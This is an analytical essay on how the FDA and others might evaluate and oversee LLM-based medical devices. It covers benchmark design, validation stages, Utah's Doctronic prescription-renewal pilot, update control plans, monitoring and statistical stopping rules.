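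| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
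| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of information, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic systems only | Carrying out multistep tasks | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

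A licensing exam tests the fourth element well and the fifth and sixth slightly. Since the exam supplies all the relevant facts, it can't show whether a system would have asked for them. Most of the safety and generalisability elements need separate tests, however high the exam score.

Developers would set the scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance. The people judging the answers, and any LLM used as a judge, would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the company that made the model. This is a sensible condition, because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in Feng and colleagues' comparison of clinical tools.

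Innolitics has long argued for LLM judges because they save money. A team with 10,000 reports to grade could have people annotate 1,000 and use those to develop a judge for the rest. But if serious errors are rare, most of the reports that even a good judge flags will be sound. Suppose that 2% of the other 9,000 reports contain a serious error, and that the judge catches all 180 of these but also flags 3% of the sound ones. It will then flag 445 reports, of which 265 are sound. The judge is still useful for finding reports that a person should read, but estimating the error rate from its flags would give about 4.9% instead of 2%.

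### Five ways to confirm performance in practice

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on real patient data from the past.
2. In a shadow deployment, the FDA's term for a silent trial, the device runs on live cases with its output hidden.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
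4. In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow new patients.

Innolitics describes these as rungs of increasing rigour and exposure to patients. That description fits the first and last, but the three in the middle test different things and can't replace one another. Testing with actors would not have revealed the Toronto kidney model's problem with image formats, and a silent trial can't show how users respond to the output.

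A silent trial doesn't work for conversational systems. A patient's second message answers the system's first question, so if the hospital hides that question, the conversation ends. The nearest substitute is to have a clinician read each reply before the patient sees it and correct it if necessary. This protects patients and records every correction, but the corrections change the rest of the conversation, so the record can't show exactly what would have happened without them.

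The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study, and it has not decided how large the other studies should be. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency asks how to choose outcomes and sample sizes when a study does not focus on the usual measures of effectiveness. It also asks whether researchers should sometimes score the clinician and the device as a team, and whether they should compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed specialist review or no care.

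The FDA suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, and the choice can determine whether a system passes. For example, a system whose advice matches the panel's in 85% of cases would look poor if the panel is the standard, but good if the median clinician matches the panel in only 80%. The median clinician is the fairer standard when an ordinary clinician is the alternative to the system, but is too lenient for cases that a hospital would otherwise send to a specialist.

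### Judging software as medicine judges doctors

The FDA modeled its two stages on a medical career, with benchmarking in place of board exams and clinical confirmation in place of supervised practice. The reasoning is that doctors aren't tested on every situation that might arise, and software that accepts any question can't be. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three earlier proposals: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and others in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists periodic re-evaluation and public reporting among the other parts of medical regulation that the approach follows.

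The comparison with medical trainees is useful because it shows why passing an exam should not be enough for approval. But supervision may work less well for software. A senior doctor expects a trainee to make mistakes and checks the work closely, whereas the dermatology physicians who used CORA often abandoned a correct answer when the system gave a wrong one. A period of supervised use is evidence of safety only if the supervisors catch errors, including ones planted to test them.

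Copies of a program also share the same faults, whereas doctors' faults vary. If a family doctor who sees one unusual form of heart attack every two years fails to recognise it, colleagues will probably catch some of the later cases. If 1,000 such practices rely on one system with the same fault, they will see 500 of these cases a year, and a second opinion from another copy won't help. Licensing software therefore requires stronger evidence about rare errors than licensing one doctor. It also requires more frequent re-evaluation, because a supplier can replace the model within months. However, the supplier can correct the fault in every practice at once.

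The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies general, human-like ability. It wants developers to test specific tasks within the intended use, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a case needs escalation. The FDA would also choose benchmark elements by intended use, so the two disagree less than the objection suggests. But the Chamber is right that a general certificate would be risky, because a hospital might take it as permission to use a system for tasks on which it had not been tested.

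### Authority, leaked questions and missing pass marks

In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so it is unclear who should decide whether software may do a doctor's job. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over such devices and expect confusion between regulators. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before release fits within existing processes, but that some of the ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Lenz also considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially new names for verification and validation, the checks device makers already perform to show that a product meets its specification and its users' needs.

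If every company used the same benchmark, FDA reviewers could compare scores directly, but a public test can leak into training data. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges this and also notes that public benchmarks may be saturated or unrepresentative. One remedy it raises is to have qualified third parties keep test sets secret and run the tests. Even a secret set becomes less reliable with reuse, so somebody would have to keep paying for new cases.

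The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including where their training data came from, known failures and how they will announce updates. A company building a device on the model could then refer to the file without seeing it. The file could help reviewers judge whether the test questions were in the model's training data. But it would not authorise the model for any use, and the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose.

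Lenz's most serious objection is that the FDA discusses how to measure performance but doesn't explain how a company should set its acceptance criteria. For a system that sorts cases, a panel can base the criteria on the number of misses it would tolerate. Open-ended advice has no single error rate, so the panel has to name specific harms and set a limit for each. Suppose it will accept at most one severely harmful recommendation in 1,000 consultations. By the rule of three, the developer must show 3,000 consultations without a severely harmful recommendation, and clinicians have to review every consultation. The FDA could reasonably require that much evidence for insulin doses, but it would be excessive for advice on poison ivy.

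### A device reportedly cleared already

Formal policy may be years away, and individual decisions may shape practice before then. Covington notes that this happened with earlier medical AI. The FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later. But it accepted the first plans for future software changes in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

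Most AI devices that the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Innolitics reports an exception, UpDoc's LLM-based device, which the FDA cleared through the lighter 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Innolitics says the LLM handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises.

That division of labour makes testing much easier. A fixed protocol always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can check it as they would ordinary software. The main thing left to test in the software is whether the LLM passes on the right information. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the LLM records 150, even a correct protocol will give the wrong instruction. Developers can measure such mistakes by comparing recordings with the values the LLM extracted. The clearance is a useful precedent for putting an LLM in front of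 an established protocol, but a weak one for letting an LLM choose the treatment itself.

### Who should produce the evidence

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicted. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters. The AMA, the main association of US doctors, wants oversight that depends on risk and protects patients while supporting innovation. Few people would disagree with that, but deciding who should do the work is harder.

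Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that those companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their case is good for anything that depends on the model, since a hospital usually can't inspect the training data or afford a large benchmark. But only the hospital can find out whether its records reach the system intact and whether its staff read the alerts. The first Epic sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another. A developer could pay for local tests and supply the tools, but it could not run the tests without the hospital.

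The argument over responsibility predates this paper. MedTech Dive reported that, in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports a similar split over generative AI in January 2025, when the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

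Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that tools for patients may need tighter controls because people without medical training are less able to recognise errors. The Chamber opposes treating these tools as riskier by default, pointing out that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

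The Chamber's example is correct, but it shows only that some patient tools are low-risk, which the grid's consequences axis already accounts for. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people chose among an LLM's suggestions little better than at random. Until a developer has tested its own product with users, a hospital should assume that patients will not catch the product's errors.

European law also scales evidence to risk without setting a general pass mark. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation must assess the product, and the manufacturer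 must justify how much clinical evidence it presents. The rule resembles the FDA's consequences axis but has no real counterpart to the FDA's other axis. Having a nurse check every output might lower a system's rank on the FDA's grid without changing its European class.

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from an older EU directive that left much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Two safety standards for the NHS in England add a further check. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and document how it has controlled them, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that puts the software into use. Sharing this work is more sensible than making either side responsible for all of it, but a documented hazard analysis does not replace testing with users.

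### Evidence for three common uses

Since the FDA has not attached evidence to positions on its grid, a hospital has to do so itself. The table gives reasonable requirements for three uses, none of which is a legal minimum:

| | Drafting notes for a clinician to check | Advising a clinician | Directing a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious failure | An invented or missing fact enters the record | The clinician accepts wrong advice | Someone with an emergency stays at home |
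| Tests of the product | Drafts compared with recordings, including varied accents | Unpublished local cases, some with information missing | Whole conversations, scored for needless as well as missed escalation |
| Tests with users | Clinicians correct drafts that contain planted errors | Clinicians work with and without the system, and some of its advice is wrong | Members of the public use it or whatever they would use otherwise |
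| Tests at the site | Several weeks of drafts, with a sample checked against recordings | Silent trial | Clinicians read replies before patients do |
| Outcomes | Errors left in signed notes, and time saved | Randomised trial if the condition is serious and no proven proxy exists | Randomised trial or staggered rollout that counts missed emergencies and needless visits |

A product can move to another column when its supplier adds a feature. Software that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but the FDA could regulate it if it also suggested diagnoses or treatments (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A hospital that bought the software for transcription should treat the new feature as a separate use and ask for the evidence in the second column, whether or not the FDA reviews it.

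The triage assistant on the out-of-hours line is in effect acting alone when it does not flag a patient. Nobody checks these patients, who may wait several hours, and a mistake could be fatal. The assistant appears to belong in the second column only because a nurse phones everyone it does flag.

The service should therefore ask for a mixture of evidence. Nurses act on the output, so the user study should involve nurses, as in the second column. The outcome study should meet the standard in the third column and count missed emergencies. The service can drop two of the FDA's ten benchmark elements, communication and multistep tasks, because the assistant doesn't write to patients or carry out a series of actions. It can't ask patients questions either, but it should recognise when a message lacks essential information and refer it to a nurse. The element on staying within scope does apply,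 because some messages will concern children, for whom the assistant isn't approved, and some patients may learn which words get them a call within ten minutes.

The service could reduce the risk by having a nurse read every unflagged message within 15 minutes. The assistant would then set only the order in which nurses read the messages. With about 32 flags a day, some 240 messages would remain, which would take about four hours to read at a minute each. The service would give up much of the time it hoped to save, but the sickest patients would still get their calls sooner. The service might then start with a silent trial and a user study and leave the randomised trial until later. The user study would still need planted misses, because a nurse who reads 240 unflagged messages a day may start to skim them.

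## Releasing in stages and withdrawing approval

Suppose the triage assistant passes every test and the nurses start using it. The evidence for its approval comes from one version of the software, one group of nurses and one year's patients, all of which will change. The vendor will update the software. Experienced nurses will leave, and their replacements will never have looked for emergencies without the assistant. A new illness may bring symptoms it has rarely had to assess. Changes like these in a deployed system's inputs, users or underlying model can alter its performance. This is called drift, and it can make a sound approval out of date.

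The service can limit the harm by releasing the assistant in stages, with the most human checking at the start, and by deciding in advance what would make it stop using the assistant. Utah is trying staged release with an AI system that does part of a doctor's job.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through software from Doctronic, a health technology company. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The AI checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and allergies, then either sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30 to 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start or change a treatment, and its list of 191 drugs excludes controlled substances. Only licensed professionals may normally authorise renewals, so the state agreed not to enforce certain rules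 against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
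| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe a stricter first phase. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the same design. The accounts may differ because the state can amend the terms in writing. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the stricter version would require at least 2,250 reviews, rather than 250, before the AI acts alone.

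Counting patients separately for each drug class is much safer than counting them across all drugs. If 250 patients were spread across 191 drugs, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug on average, and good decisions about allergy tablets are weak evidence of good decisions about blood thinners. Even after 250 renewals in one class without a harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

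The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase. Without a number, supporters and critics can disagree about whether the same results meet that standard.

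The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it began. In April, 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable defence of the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases.

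The state has since changed some of its oversight. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an outside evaluation has begun and the state has removed one drug from the list. In July, doctors were still checking every renewal, though the company expected to move to full automation soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). By October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026)).

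### What 97% agreement means

Doctronic reports 97% agreement between its AI and doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains where the figure comes from. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

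Sending only the disagreements to a second doctor can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had reviewed every case and also objected to 9%, with the same 3% of cases rejected by both, at least one doctor would have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%. The same recommendations would then give three different results:

| Standard | Share of recommended renewals that meet it |
|---|---|
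| Either doctor approves | 97% |
| First doctor approves | 91% |
| Both doctors approve | About 85% (estimate) |

Most renewal requests are also routine. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, so they would have renewed about 74% of all requests. A program that approved everything would have agreed with the first doctor about 74% of the time. The AI's 91% is clearly better, but the improvement is smaller than it looks without this baseline.

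The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI misses that a patient's kidneys are deteriorating, the doctor may agree with its decision because the doctor doesn't know either. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues pointed out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the system can see lab results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests to be used safely. The AI is supposed to ask whether patients have had these tests, but a patient may not remember the result.

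An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish a harmless difference of opinion from a dangerous renewal. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had given the state. They cover 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is 0.6% if doctors reviewed all the requests, and more than 2% if they reviewed only those the AI completed. In its first status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that no one had reported a serious incident and that the disagreements so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

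In its application, Doctronic had cited a higher figure, a 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, but it came from 500 urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals. The pilot's own data are more relevant. They suggest that the AI decides much as a doctor would when reading the same answers, but they can't show that those answers are sufficient or that patients do as well as they would after seeing their own doctor.

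The evidence may also soon apply to an older version of the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The additional approvals would come from cases that the AI now refuses, so the 91% figure would not apply to them.

### Updates agreed in advance

US device makers can get permission for this sort of change before they make it. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks and how it will control them. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can release updates that meet its terms without another submission. Other significant changes still need a new review.

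For the triage assistant, a plan might allow the vendor to retrain the software on recent messages if each new version meets the original thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. It should not allow the vendor to extend the assistant to children, because that would change the intended use.

If testing each update properly requires 409 new emergencies, four updates a year would use 1,636 of the roughly 2,000 the line receives. The vendor could group small changes into one or two releases a year, or several services could share their cases.

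### When the supplier changes the model

A plan works best when the maker controls the software, but many products depend on an LLM from another company. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for the agency's advisers, notes that these models may not be medical devices themselves and "are intended to change rapidly over time". The device maker can't describe a supplier's future changes in detail, and may not learn of them until they happen.

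The maker's contract should fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it, with enough time to test the replacement. The maker can then run a silent trial of the replacement and compare it with the old version on the same messages.

The comparison should include individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 8 of the same 409 emergencies, but only three of the misses are the same. Both have a sensitivity of 98%, yet the new version misses five patients whom the old one caught. The versions differ on ten cases, which a clinician can read in an afternoon. If the five new misses are all strokes, the service should refuse the update despite the equal scores.

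Keeping the old version also has risks, since it may have known faults or follow outdated guidelines. If the supplier withdraws it before the replacement has passed, the service must manage without the assistant, so it needs enough nurses who still practise triage unaided. Keeping up that capacity will reduce the savings.

### What to monitor

Each kind of monitoring misses something, so the service needs several:

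| What the service checks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A private set of test messages, rerun every day | A change in the model, even under the same name | Changes in patients or nurses |
| The number, length and language of messages, and the number of flags | New kinds of patients, broken connections | Wrong decisions that leave the totals unchanged |
| A random sample of cases, reviewed by clinicians | Poor advice and missing information | Rare errors |
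| Complaints from patients and staff | Problems that people notice | Harm that nobody connects with the assistant |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | Missed emergencies | Recent errors, and patients treated elsewhere |

The number of flags is easy to monitor but a poor guide to safety. If the assistant's sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, it would miss another 200 emergencies a year, but the average number of flags would fall only from 32 a day to about 31.5, a change too small to notice.

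Random review has a similar weakness. At the required sensitivity and specificity, the assistant leaves about 88,300 contacts a year unflagged, including 100 emergencies. Clinicians who reviewed 5% of these contacts would read 4,415 messages and find about five emergencies. Matching every contact with hospital records would find far more emergencies with less reading. The third phase in Utah also relies on a small sample. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, doctors who reviewed 10% of renewals would see one harmful case for every 10,000 renewals the AI issued. They would learn more by reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs, such as blood thinners.

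### A rule for stopping

Under the Utah agreement, either the state or the company can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. Before the first patient uses the system, there should still be a limit for when to end the pilot, because after a bad month a company will tend to blame chance, while a critic will blame the system.

The triage panel accepted up to 100 missed emergencies a year in 100,000 contacts, or one serious error per 1,000. At that rate, 5,000 contacts should bring about five. If the errors are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The chance of eleven or more is

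1 − Σ (e⁻⁵ × 5ⁱ ÷ *i*!) = 0.014, summing from *i* = 0 to 10,

or about 1.4%. Eleven errors would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is too high.

That is the chance for a single check. The line receives 5,000 contacts about every 18 days, so it would make 20 such checks a year. The chance that an assistant with an acceptable error rate would reach the limit at least once is

1 − 0.9863²⁰ = 0.24,

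or 24%. Raising the limit to 13 errors reduces this to 4%, but the service then takes longer to notice a real problem:

| True serious errors per 1,000 contacts | Chance of 11 or more in 5,000 contacts | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 42% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |

If the error rate doubles, the service will reach the limit of 11 after an average of 2.4 checks and the limit of 13 after an average of 4.8. The stricter standard of proof therefore adds about six weeks and 12 missed emergencies before the limit is reached.

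Using both limits would be sensible. At 11 errors, the service investigates and has nurses reread the unflagged messages. At 13, it withdraws the assistant. The service should also keep a running total, with its own limit, because a moderate increase in the error rate may never trigger either rule. For example, four checks with 9, 10, 9 and 10 errors would each stay below 11, but they add up to 38 errors in 20,000 contacts. An assistant with an acceptable error rate would produce 38 or more less than once in 1,000 times.

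Withdrawing the assistant sends patients back to triage by nurses, who miss about seven emergencies per 5,000 contacts. The nurses would reach the limit of 11 in about one check in ten. An assistant that misses six emergencies per 5,000 contacts is slightly worse than the panel wanted but still better than the nurses, so the service should compare the two before making the withdrawal permanent. Some faults, such as the software cutting off the end of every message, call for stopping the assistant after a single case.

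These calculations assume that the service finds every error. If it finds only half of them and the true rate doubles to about ten per 5,000 contacts, it will count about five, the same number it expected from a safe system.

### Releasing earlier in return for more monitoring

In August 2026, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The main difficulty with this trade is incomplete counts, but there are good arguments for it. Delay harms patients if the present care is poor, and an LLM may be obsolete by the time a long trial ends. Trials before release are also too small to find rare harms, which only wide use can reveal. If a system seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no such case.

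Wide use reveals a rare harm only if someone connects the injury with the software. Suppose a million people use the system, 100 suffer serious harm, and doctors report one case in 20. The manufacturer will receive five reports, perhaps from five hospitals over several months, and each may look like bad luck. In Utah, Doctronic must report harmful prescription renewals that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who falls ill may tell only their own doctor.

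Hospitals may reorganise their work around a product before evidence of harm appears, which makes the product harder to withdraw. Earlier release is easiest to justify when harm would appear quickly, someone follows every patient, and there is a fixed limit on how many people use the system before the next decision. It is much harder to justify when the only monitoring is an address where people can send complaints.

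The FDA is testing a version of this trade in its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot covers digital devices for certain chronic diseases, used in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving patients' health. For the manufacturers it selects, the FDA does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing and the rules for investigational devices. These requirements can also include informed consent. In return, companies must collect data from the devices' use, share them with the FDA and later apply for authorisation, according to *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

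The FDA selected the first participant, the diabetes technology company Dexcom, in July 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that three more had joined by 21 August. Cadence has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication. SonderMind is developing an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any AI-enabled device for mental health.

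Monitoring should work better for Cadence's tool than for Limbic's. Clinicians can measure blood pressure every week, and lowering it is known to prevent strokes. Depression often improves or worsens by itself, and patients who feel worse may stop using the product, so the company loses track of the people it most needs to follow. MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not meant for people who are suicidal, but a patient may become suicidal after starting it. If 10 of 200 users become suicidal, SonderMind can't tell whether its app contributed unless it knows how many similar patients became suicidal without it.
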